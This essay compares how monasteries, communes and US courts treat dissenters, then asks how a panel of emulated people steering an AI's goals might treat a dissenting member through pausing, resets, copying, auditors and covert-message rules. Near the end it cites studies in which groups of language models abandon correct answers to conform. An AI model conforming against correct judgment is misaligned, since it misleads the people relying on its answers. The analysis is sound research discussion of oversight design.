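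Benedict's procedure applies to a monk who is stubborn, disobedient or proud, who grumbles, or who defies his seniors. In the translation in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *Excommunication for Faults*, the seniors first counsel the monk twice in private. If he doesn't change, they rebuke him in front of everyone. If that fails too, he is excommunicated, which here means excluded from the shared life of the house, provided he understands what the punishment means. If he doesn't understand it, he faces corporal punishment instead.

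Under the Rule of Benedict, a monk loses only his place at the common table for a slight fault, but for a serious one he must also prostrate himself after each service until the abbot tells him to stop. One chapter covers monks who associate with an excommunicated man without permission, and another covers how the abbot should care for the excommunicated. If repeated correction fails, the monk is beaten with a rod, and if that fails, the whole community prays for him. The last step is to expel the member to protect everyone else, according to SermonIndex's summary of a version written for nuns.

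This differs from the treatment of the climbers ostracised at McMurdo station. The monk hears the complaint in private before the others act on it, one person remains responsible for him, and he can earn his way back. An ostracised crew member may have none of these protections. In a group that can't break up, a recognised way to end the punishment is probably the most useful of the three, because without one people can keep shunning someone for years after they have forgotten why.

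But the procedure doesn't protect dissent. Benedict listed grumbling alongside disobedience, and a member who "wants to defend her conduct" after repeated punishment makes matters worse for herself. In the Rule, he also told abbots to ask the whole community for advice on important matters, but monks were to give it humbly and leave the decision to the abbot. A monk who gave his opinion once and then accepted the decision was safe, but one who kept raising it could be made to eat alone.

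The long life of the Rule doesn't show how often communities have used its penalties. *Excommunication for Faults* (2026), from the Erie Benedictines, a community of American sisters, presents the chapter as the reading for 30 October 2026, but a community can read a passage about corporal punishment without practising it. A group can also last without treating its members well. The ethnography of the English monastery examines the harm done by sexual abuse there.

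Old monasteries can still split. In August 2025 the abbot of St Catherine's on Mount Sinai, an Orthodox monastery outside the Benedictine tradition, returned after a long absence to face what he called a "small group of coup-plotting monks". He said they attacked and insulted him, and that monks loyal to him pushed back. His opponents gave a very different account, according to OrthoChristian's *Crisis at St. Catherine's Monastery* (2025). If the abbot is right, a lifelong commitment did not stop the dispute from becoming physical.

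### Communes and what they demanded

Communes offer more cases than monasteries, and many failed quickly, so researchers can compare them with those that lasted. Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, studied how nineteenth-century American communities kept their members, and counted a community as successful if it lasted at least 25 years.

Kanter described three kinds of commitment and two ways a community could build each. Members stay if they would lose a lot by leaving, so communities asked them to give things up (sacrifice) and to put in money or labour (investment). Members grow attached to one another if they loosen their ties to outsiders (renunciation) and share daily life (communion). They accept the group's norms if the group breaks down their independent sense of self (mortification) and persuades them to defer to a higher authority (surrender). Communities that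 used these methods generally lasted longer.

The third kind of commitment is the most relevant to dissent. At the Oneida Community in New York State, members practiced mutual criticism, in which one person sat in silence while others described his or her faults. This gave people a place to complain about one another, which many isolated crews lack. But the criticism was about the person's character, and someone trained to accept it may find it harder to argue that the group is wrong.

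Other scholars have objected that the 25-year standard doesn't consider whether a commune achieved what its members had joined it for. The standard could rate a community that made it very hard to leave above one that let unhappy people go, which is a serious weakness for a study of how groups treat dissenters.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, counted the demands that 83 nineteenth-century communes made on their members. Wilson, in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, says these included limits on diet, property, dress and sex. They tested the theory that such demands are costly signals, which keep out people who only want free food and a roof because giving up meat or marriage is hard to fake for long. Religious communes with more demands tended to last longer, but secular communes with more demands did not. Rees (2009), in *Why religious communes succeed and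 secular ones fail*, suggests that secular members have less to gain in return, since all their rewards have to come from life in the commune.

Demanding sacrifices from members would also keep out many future dissenters. Someone who doubts that celibacy is necessary is unlikely to join a celibate commune, or may leave in the first month. The remaining members would then argue less, even if the commune had never punished anyone for disagreeing. A commune's entry requirements may therefore explain its lack of arguments better than its treatment of members does. A commune that survives for decades could also end up with more demands because it has had more time to make rules.

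Averages across communes give little information about what happened when members objected. The Harmony Society, a celibate German religious community in Pennsylvania, had a well-documented schism in 1832, when about a third of its members left with a newcomer who had challenged the leader, George Rapp. The Society paid them a settlement and continued into the early twentieth century. By Kanter's standard it was a great success despite the schism.

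More recent communes don't follow the same pattern. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker analysed 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other factors. Larger communes, older ones and those that owned their land did better. A commune's size and property may matter more to its survival than its beliefs or how it treats dissent.

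### Judges who publish their disagreements

Dissenters are most secure on the US Supreme Court. Its nine justices are appointed for life and often serve for decades, and a justice who is outvoted can publish an opinion explaining why they disagree. Only Congress can remove a justice, by impeachment, so the others can't expel a dissenter. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) reports that at least one justice dissented in 62% of the Court's cases between 1952 and 2008.

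Judges on the federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, also serve for life and may publish dissents. Yet a dissent appeared in only 7.8% of a sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, and in 2.6% of all cases the courts decided on the merits between 1990 and 2007. Epstein and colleagues attribute the gap to dissent aversion, a judge's reluctance to dissent even when he disagrees.

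Judges' dissents are thought to be a burden mainly because the dissenter has to write an extra opinion and the majority has to answer it. In the US courts of appeals, majority opinions were about 1,380 words longer when a judge dissented, after allowing for the court's workload and whether it had reversed the lower court. Colleagues who resent the extra work may be less willing to support the dissenter's opinions later. The benefits of dissenting are usually small. When a Supreme Court decision drew one dissenting opinion, courts of appeals later cited the dissent about 1.5 times on average and the majority opinion 145 times.

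Part of the gap is simple arithmetic, since nine people are more likely to disagree than three, the usual number on an appeals panel. Epstein and colleagues write the chance of at least one dissent as:

chance of a dissent = d × [1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of judges, p is the chance that each favours the side bringing the appeal, and d is the chance that a disagreement leads to a published dissent. If p is 0.7, three judges disagree 63% of the time and nine judges 96% of the time. With the same d, the larger panel would publish dissents about one and a half times as often, but it actually does so about eight times as often.

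The formula understates the effect of the number of judges, because d is the same whether one judge has lost the vote or four have. If each outvoted judge instead decides separately whether to dissent, and p is again 0.7, then judges who dissent in 7.8% of cases in groups of three would do so in about 28% of cases in a group of nine. That is still less than half the Supreme Court's rate. The justices also choose most of their cases, which are often politically divisive, and each writes only 8 to 10 majority opinions a year, compared with an average of 54 for an appeals judge. Comparing the two levels of court can't show how much each of these differences matters.

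Comparing the courts of appeals with one another avoids some of these problems. Judges there sit in panels of three drawn from a larger group, called a circuit. In a small circuit, the same judges sit together more often, so they have more reason to stay on good terms. Epstein and colleagues found that dissents were rarer in circuits with fewer judges and in those with heavier caseloads, and more common where judges differed more in ideology.

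This suggests that people who will keep working together hold back their disagreements, much as the Mars-105 crew avoided confrontation. But Supreme Court justices sit together in every case and dissent far more. Epstein and colleagues think that a lighter workload makes each dissent less irritating, and that a judge is less likely to resent dissent when everybody does it. They also note that relations among the justices have varied from good to very poor over time, with no apparent link to how often they dissented. Frequent contact may discourage dissent in groups where dissent is rare, but make little difference once it is normal.

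Even on the Supreme Court, many disagreements disappear before anyone outside sees them. Between 1969 and 1985, in 36.6% of cases, at least one justice switched sides between the first private vote and publication, generally to join the majority. Justice White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had first voted with the minority, but went the other way in only 3.3%. Good arguments may explain some of these switches, but others probably reflect a wish not to make trouble over a minor point. *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?* (Epstein and colleagues, 2012) argues that even a slight dislike of dissenting can produce a unanimous decision when little is at stake.

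Blackman (2013), in *Judge Ginsburg on High Number of Dissents on the D.C. Circuit*, attributes that court's many dissents to two judges, Mikva and Wald. A group's dissent rate may therefore depend as much on who belongs to it as on how it treats dissenters, especially if it is small.

### Exit, expulsion and a right to disagree

| Group | Leaving | Expulsion | Contact with outsiders | Formal place for dissent |
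|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampson's novices | Possible at any time | By the senior monks | Limited | None, until Gregory started the meetings |
| Monks under Benedict's Rule | Breaks a lifelong vow | Last step after repeated correction | Limited | Advice to the abbot, who decides |
| Nineteenth-century communes | Possible, but often costly | Varied | Often restricted | Varied |
| US Supreme Court | By resigning or retiring | Only by Congress | Ordinary life outside work | Published dissents |

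The Supreme Court is the only one of these groups in which a member can disagree in public for decades and keep the same standing and pay. It differs from the others in almost every column, so the comparison can't show which difference protects the dissenter. Judges on the courts of appeals have the same job security and the same right to publish dissents but seldom publish one, so those protections alone are not enough to produce much open dissent.

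How a group makes decisions probably also affects how it treats dissenters. Five justices can decide a case without persuading the other four, who can publish their objections without delaying the decision. In a jury that must be unanimous, one holdout can block the verdict, so the others have much more reason to press him. But they can also report that they cannot agree and go home. A commune arguing over its leader or its money has no final vote that everyone accepts and no such easy way out.

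Life outside work may also help dissenting justices. A justice whose colleagues are annoyed with him can have dinner with his family, but a monk excluded from the common table has nowhere else to eat. Many communes deliberately weakened their members' outside ties, which made exclusion more painful. Monasteries and communes therefore resemble an isolated crew more than courts do in the ways that make rejection hard to bear, and they gave dissenters less protection.

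Much of this evidence comes from groups that survived. Benedict's procedure is famous because his communities lasted, while small communes that soon broke up over a quarrel often left few records. If most groups that handled dissent badly disappeared early, the survivors would make long-term life together look more peaceful than it usually is. Sampson's study is valuable partly because he was already in the monastery when the novitiate broke up.

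The Supreme Court's survival is even less informative. The president and the Senate replace any justice who leaves, so the Court would have lasted just as long if its members had treated every dissenter badly.

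## How might a panel of emulated people treat a member who disagrees?

Whoever controls a panel of emulated people could pause a dissenter, return him to an earlier state of mind or copy the other members to outnumber him further. Monks can expel a colleague and judges can stop listening to one, but they can't do any of these things. How the panel treats a dissenter would therefore depend on its rules and software as well as on whether the others like him.

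### Where the idea comes from

The most exact version of the idea involves only one person. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes a way to give a powerful AI system a goal without first writing down what humans value. The proposal is to describe mathematically one human brain and a setting in which that person could think for a very long time, then tell the system to pursue whatever goal the person would settle on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below some enormous limit, which is an exact definition even if nobody ever does the count. Similarly, the AI system would have to estimate what the person would conclude, and the centuries of thinking might never take place.

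Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI. A later reply in the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, evidently by him, says the sketch never needed to put the person in a "box", a model that reproduces how someone responds to what they see and hear. It says the other part, seeing what a person would do in a "favorable" environment, is probably more important. Crew research is relevant because people can suffer for disagreeing even in a comfortable environment.

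According to the blog post, choosing whose brain to emulate would be extremely controversial, and one possible way out is to simulate many people and look for some sort of consensus. A member who won't agree then becomes a problem for the others, which can't happen when one person thinks alone.

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argue for a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time to work out what kind of future to aim for. Because a whole civilisation would take part, rather than just a panel, someone with an unpopular view could look for allies among millions of people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on when emulations might arrive, mentions that emulations might take part in a long reflection but doesn't develop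 the idea.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An organisation could test copies of one person for loyalty, save a version it trusted and make any number of copies from it. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work to prevent "ideological drift".

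The economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared values would come so easily. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that copies adapt to the tasks they do and that there may be no simple way to merge them again. He thought contracts and property rights could achieve most of what Shulman wanted from loyalty. Even so, most emulations in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* are temporary copies, deleted after a short task, and employers usually copy whole teams at once. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, employers copy the most successful teams as many times as they need.

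Shulman and Hanson were writing mainly about workers, soldiers and inspectors, and none of these writers designed a small panel in detail. The proposal puts their ideas together. Suppose that the panel has seven members, all different people, who deliberate for 30 years of subjective time. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, has emulations running at up to a thousand times human speed. At that speed, the time that passes outside is:

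30 × 365 days ÷ 1,000 ≈ 11 days

Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2026, researchers can map every connection in the brain of a worm with 302 neurons, but doing the same for the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is far from technically or economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?*

### Which causes of friction would carry over?

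Thirty years is as long as forty nine-month winters in a row. The longest postings in the crew studies lasted just over two years. The studies can therefore show which conditions cause trouble early on, but not whether people get used to them after ten years.

Crowding should matter much less, because each member could have a house and a stretch of virtual coast to walk along. But lack of space may never have been the main problem, since the men with more room were the more hostile ones in the Navy's 21-day study. At Concordia, members reported more conflict when they had more contact, and a panel's work consists of contact with the same six people.

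A panel member might also have less privacy than a submariner. Anders Sandberg, who has written about the ethics of emulation, said in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* that emulations could lack privacy and that others could copy, edit or instantly erase them. Shulman's loyalty tests include staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. A member who suspects that the organisers can read her thoughts may try to avoid having doubts, even in private.

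Fatigue should also be less of a problem, because the panel's world could include plenty of sleep and no polar night. But *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives a reason to be careful about making life too easy. It suggests that the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, is part of what makes people care about others, even though its author is less charitable when hungry. Panel members who have gone 30 years without hunger or exhaustion may judge a world that contains hunger differently from the people who live in it.

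The loss of physical danger has more mixed effects, and it is probably the change that would hurt a dissenter most. No generator can fail in the panel's world, so nobody needs to be angry with the electrician. But needing the electrician also gives a crew a reason to put up with his opinions, whereas the other six panel members could manage without any one member's work. The panel would also lack the shared danger that helped the Bulgarian expedition members trust people they disliked.

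Being unable to leave could be a smaller or a larger problem for an emulated panel than for a polar crew. The organisers could let members leave whenever they liked, which no polar station can do in winter, but it is not obvious where they would go. A member who left after ten subjective years would find that less than four days had passed outside. The person whose brain the organisers had scanned would presumably still have the house, job and spouse that the emulation remembered. A member might stay on a panel she hated if the organisers had not prepared another place for her.

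Sealing the panel would worsen the shortage of companions, because each of its seven members would have only six possible friends for three decades. In the winter-over crews, those with fewer mutual friendships had more depression and anxiety. The organisers could add emulated people who were not on the panel. A dissenter would benefit most, since she could have dinner with somebody who had no stake in the argument.

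Copies of a member could also provide company. According to *Superorganism*, a wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012), a group of uploaded minds could consist of many different people or many copies of one. Seven copies of one person would have little to quarrel about at first, but their agreement would carry no more weight than one person's opinion.

Complaints in isolated crews tended to fall on a few people, and a panel seems likely to repeat this if its verdicts must be unanimous. The main risk is that the panel can't agree, and the member who objects would be the most visible obstacle. The others would be partly right to blame her, because she would be holding up the verdict. But the question might also be badly posed, or too hard for any of them, and then blaming her for the whole delay would be scapegoating. Majority voting would remove that grievance, because she could no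 longer block a verdict alone.

Slow answers from outside would be much worse for a panel than for any crew, because an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would experience each delay as a thousand times longer.

| Time outside before an answer arrives | How long a panel member waits |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| A weekend | 5.5 years |

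A panel that complained on Friday evening to an office closed until Monday would have good reason to stop asking for help. It might also come to see outsiders as irrelevant, and then nobody outside would hear about it if the others were mistreating a member.

The members' values would almost certainly change, since deliberation is meant to let people change their minds. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson warns that parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and that detecting this could take a lot of resources. In Mars-105, tension over differences in values grew within 105 days. Over thirty years, the values of seven people would have far more time to diverge.

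The members' views might also shift together, away from those of people outside. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical.ai with questions from Stuart* argues that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they are part of. On a sealed panel, a member could win status only from the other six. If the respected members came to favour a strange view, the rest might adopt it for that reason, and the dissenter would be the last member who still thought like an ordinary outsider.

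### What could the others do with a dissenter?

Suppose the panel has to decide whether humanity should settle other star systems soon or wait a few thousand years. After 12 years, six members favour settling soon, and one favours waiting and is convinced that the others are wrong. The panel and its organisers have at least eight options.

| Option | Nearest human parallel | Vote that outsiders would see |
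|---|---|---|
| Argue on | A jury that is still deliberating | None yet |
| Record the dissent | A Supreme Court justice's published dissent | 6–1, with her reasons |
| Ignore her | Student clubs that talked less and less to the dissenter | 6–1 |
| Exclude her | Novices whom senior monks expelled | 6–0 |
| Pause her | A member suspended from a parliament | 6–0 |
| Restore her to an earlier state | No close parallel; perhaps a retrial | 6–1 or 7–0 |
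| Replace her | An alternate juror | 6–1 or 7–0 |
| Split the panel | A commune that divides after a quarrel | Two separate verdicts |

The panel could keep debating without delaying outsiders much, since another year for its members takes about nine hours outside. This is the best option while anyone has something new to say, because both sides can still change their minds. But the members would lose patience long before the organisers did, and no experiment shows how six people would feel about an objection they had been hearing for years. The panel could put the question aside for a year and come back to it, as long as members didn't see this as a polite way of dropping it.

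Recording the dissent gives outsiders the most information, because they learn how the vote went and can judge whether the lone member had the better argument. But appeals judges seem to dissent less because they have to keep working with the same colleagues, and the panel's dissenter would have to spend another 18 years with hers. One solution would be to let every member write a sealed opinion that only outsiders could read, after the deliberation ended.

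If the other members ignored the dissenter, the vote would stay at 6–1, but the majority's case would be weaker than it looked because nobody had tested it against her later objections. This neglect would also be hard to detect, since no rule requires members to listen. Outsiders would have to go through the transcripts and count how often anyone answered her. They might find that she had stopped speaking in year 14 and wrongly conclude that she had run out of arguments.

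Excluding her from the meetings changes the verdict to 6–0. Someone who reads only the result would think six people had considered the question and agreed. If she still lived in the same small virtual world, her position would be roughly that of a crew member whom everyone shuns in June. When the monastery expelled Brother Gregory, his allies soon left too, which showed everyone how deep the division was. If a panel's members could not leave, there would be no such warning.

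Pausing her has the same effect on the vote, and the majority might find it easier to accept because she would feel nothing. If the organisers restarted her at the end, less than seven days later by outside clocks, she would meet colleagues who had lived 18 years without her. A less obvious version is to run her more slowly. At a tenth of the others' speed, she would have 1.8 years to prepare her case while they had 18. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* estimates that the slowest emulations would have experienced only about a year if they had been running since the beginning of the universe. At such speeds, according to the post, immortality "looks a lot like dying".

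Pausing a member is probably the option most open to abuse, because a paused colleague doesn't complain or look unhappy. People who ostracise a crewmate have to see him at breakfast, and some may feel ashamed and relent.

A panel could reset a member who disagrees by deleting her current version and restarting her from a copy saved before she formed her objection. Shulman proposes regular resets for teams that would inspect other countries for treaty violations. Resets suit that job because an inspector whose loyalties have changed endangers the people she inspects. But a panel member who changes her mind may have learned something, and resetting her to prevent drift would erase it.

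Some emulated people might not mind being replaced with an earlier copy of themselves. Shulman notes that, on views of personal identity that emphasise psychological similarity, replacing an emulation with a copy from the night before might be no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. The comparison is weaker if the person would lose five years.

Restoring only the dissenter to an earlier state also makes it easy to manufacture agreement. If she has an even chance of agreeing each time, there is about a 97% chance that she would agree at least once in five attempts, and the organisers could stop as soon as she did. The other six would also have an advantage, because they would remember the earlier arguments and she would not. It would be fairer to restart the whole panel ten times from its first day. If somebody reached the same objection in nine of the ten runs, outsiders would know that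 it was more than one person's stubbornness.

Replacing the dissenter is like bringing in an alternate juror. American courts allow this when a juror falls ill, but not merely because she disagrees about the evidence. If an alternate joins a federal jury during deliberations, the jury must start deliberating again. A panel could also start over, since twelve years of its debate take less than four and a half days outside. But if the members restarted from their original state, they would lose those twelve years. If they kept their memories, the newcomer would join six people who had already settled on an opinion and developed a private vocabulary over twelve years.

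Splitting the panel avoids forcing anyone to agree. When a commune splits, as the Harmony Society did, it divides its members and money. A panel of emulations could split without losing anyone, because the organisers could copy all seven members and have one panel work on settling soon and the other on waiting. Outsiders would then have to choose between two verdicts. That may be annoying, but it is honest if the question divides careful people and the organisers read both reports.

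The choice between these options depends heavily on who controls them. If the six could pause or restore a colleague by majority vote, they would be tempted to do so whenever an argument dragged on. If only outsiders could do it, a quarrel could do less damage, but the outsiders could remove anyone whose conclusions they disliked.

### How copying and replacing change the count

If every running mind has one vote, the other members can shrink the dissenter's share of the vote by copying themselves, even if nobody changes their mind. She starts with 1/7 of the votes, or about 14%. If each of the six others makes one copy, 13 minds vote and her share falls to 1/13, or just under 8%. This wouldn't affect a simple majority decision, since six votes already beat one, but it would matter if, for example, the rules guaranteed a chapter in the final report to any view with at least 10% support.

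In a closer vote, copying could reverse the result. If four members want to settle soon and three want to wait, the three can each make one copy and win by six votes to four. The four would then copy themselves too, and the outcome would depend on which side had access to more computers.

The obvious remedy is one vote per original person, however many copies exist. This works well at first, when two copies of the same person think almost alike. After 20 years apart, they may disagree, and two people who now have little in common would have to share one vote. The rule would still be better than one vote per copy, because nobody could gain votes by making copies.

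Replacement distorts the result in a way that outsiders would find harder to notice. Suppose that 30% of people would favour waiting, however long they discussed it, and that the organisers choose seven members at random. The chance that at least one of them favours waiting is:

1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92

About 92% of panels would therefore include at least one person who wants to wait. If each panel replaced whoever was in the minority with another random person until everyone agreed, every panel would report a unanimous verdict, although only about 8% were unanimous at the start.

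Different panels would reach different verdicts. In about 13% of random panels, at least four of the seven members would favour waiting, so the panel would replace the people who wanted to settle soon. Outsiders would see a unanimous verdict whichever way the first majority leaned, so the unanimity would give them no evidence about which answer was right.

The organisers could repair much of the damage by publishing how many people they had used. When the majority wants to settle soon, filling seven seats with people who agree takes ten people on average, because only seven in ten hold that view. Adding "three replaced" to "seven in favour" would give the reader a fair idea of how people divide.

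Real members would sometimes persuade each other, so the proportions would be less tidy. Persuasion also makes a unanimous verdict worth more, provided the people who changed their minds were free not to. Members lose that freedom once they learn that the panel replaces dissenters.

### Experiments with groups of language models

In 2025, Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang found that the AI language models they tested tended to conform to other speakers, even when those speakers were wrong. That year, Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield reported that debate could make groups of models less accurate, because some abandoned a correct answer after reading the others' arguments. In 2026, Aneesh Pappu and colleagues found that teams of models did worse than their best member, partly because they compromised between its view and the others'. These results resemble Asch's, but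 they are weak evidence about emulated people. Developers train models to be agreeable and to imitate human writing, and models from the same developer may share the same mistakes. The experiments also use short exchanges between models that have no friendships to lose and won't spend decades with the same colleagues. An accurate emulation would behave as the scanned person would, so experiments on people are the better guide, though the model studies do show that a group running on computers can overrule a member who is right.

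### What could better design fix?

A supporter of the proposal could reply that most of these troubles come from running the panel badly. A polar station can't give its crew private houses, full nights of sleep and a flight home in July, but a panel's organisers could offer the equivalent of all three and appoint outside auditors. This is a good reply as far as comfort is concerned, and a rested member with somewhere to go in the evening would probably find it easier to hold out against the others.

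To leave safely, a member would need a community of other emulations running at a similar speed and a guarantee that nobody would delete her. Her sealed opinion should still count, or the others could win the vote by making her miserable enough to leave. Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. That might suit someone who left after a subjective year, but someone who left after 25 subjective years would return to friends who had last seen the original person about nine days earlier.

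Hanson suggests that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist, which would help too. Members could settle in advance who may pause them and under what conditions. But an agreement someone makes at 50 would bind a very different person at 75, much as a monk's vow does. The organisers could ask each member privately, perhaps once a year, whether she still accepted the terms.

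Asking for consent would also affect who joined. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. People who think the person dies would probably refuse to join a panel that restored its members from saved copies. The panel would then have few members who held that view, although it might have to decide questions that depend on personal identity. Communes that demanded celibacy probably lost many potential critics in the same way.

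If the panel talked for four hours a day, 30 years would produce about 44,000 hours of conversation. An auditor listening for 2,000 hours a year would need about 22 years to hear it all. Auditors would have to sample the recordings, search them with software or run at the panel's speed themselves. A fast auditor who lived alongside the panel for decades would also have to get along with its members, as the ESA doctor at Concordia has to get along with the crew.

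Giving each member an alarm might work better than constant supervision. Shulman wanted every member of his inspection teams to have an independent way to alert the outside world. On a panel, the alarm could pause all seven members until a person outside had looked into the complaint. The answer might take a day, but nobody on the panel would experience the wait, which would remove most of the harm from slow replies. But a member could misuse the alarm to stall a vote.

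Shulman also suggested that messages from the teams should be short and public to prevent secret codes, but a private alarm would be much safer for a dissenter. Fear of being shunned was one reason victims of harassment in Antarctica kept quiet, and a member who had to live with the other six for another 18 years could reasonably do the same if everyone would see who had raised the alarm.

The organisers could also run many panels at once, each with different people, and compare the verdicts. If twenty panels met separately, one quarrel or domineering member could spoil only one of them. With enough computers, the exercise would still take 11 days, but the members would live through a total of 4,200 years. Sandberg pointed out that an emulation might have a life not worth experiencing and be unable to say so. Running more panels would make the verdict more reliable, but more people might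 spend decades as the unhappy member of a group of seven.
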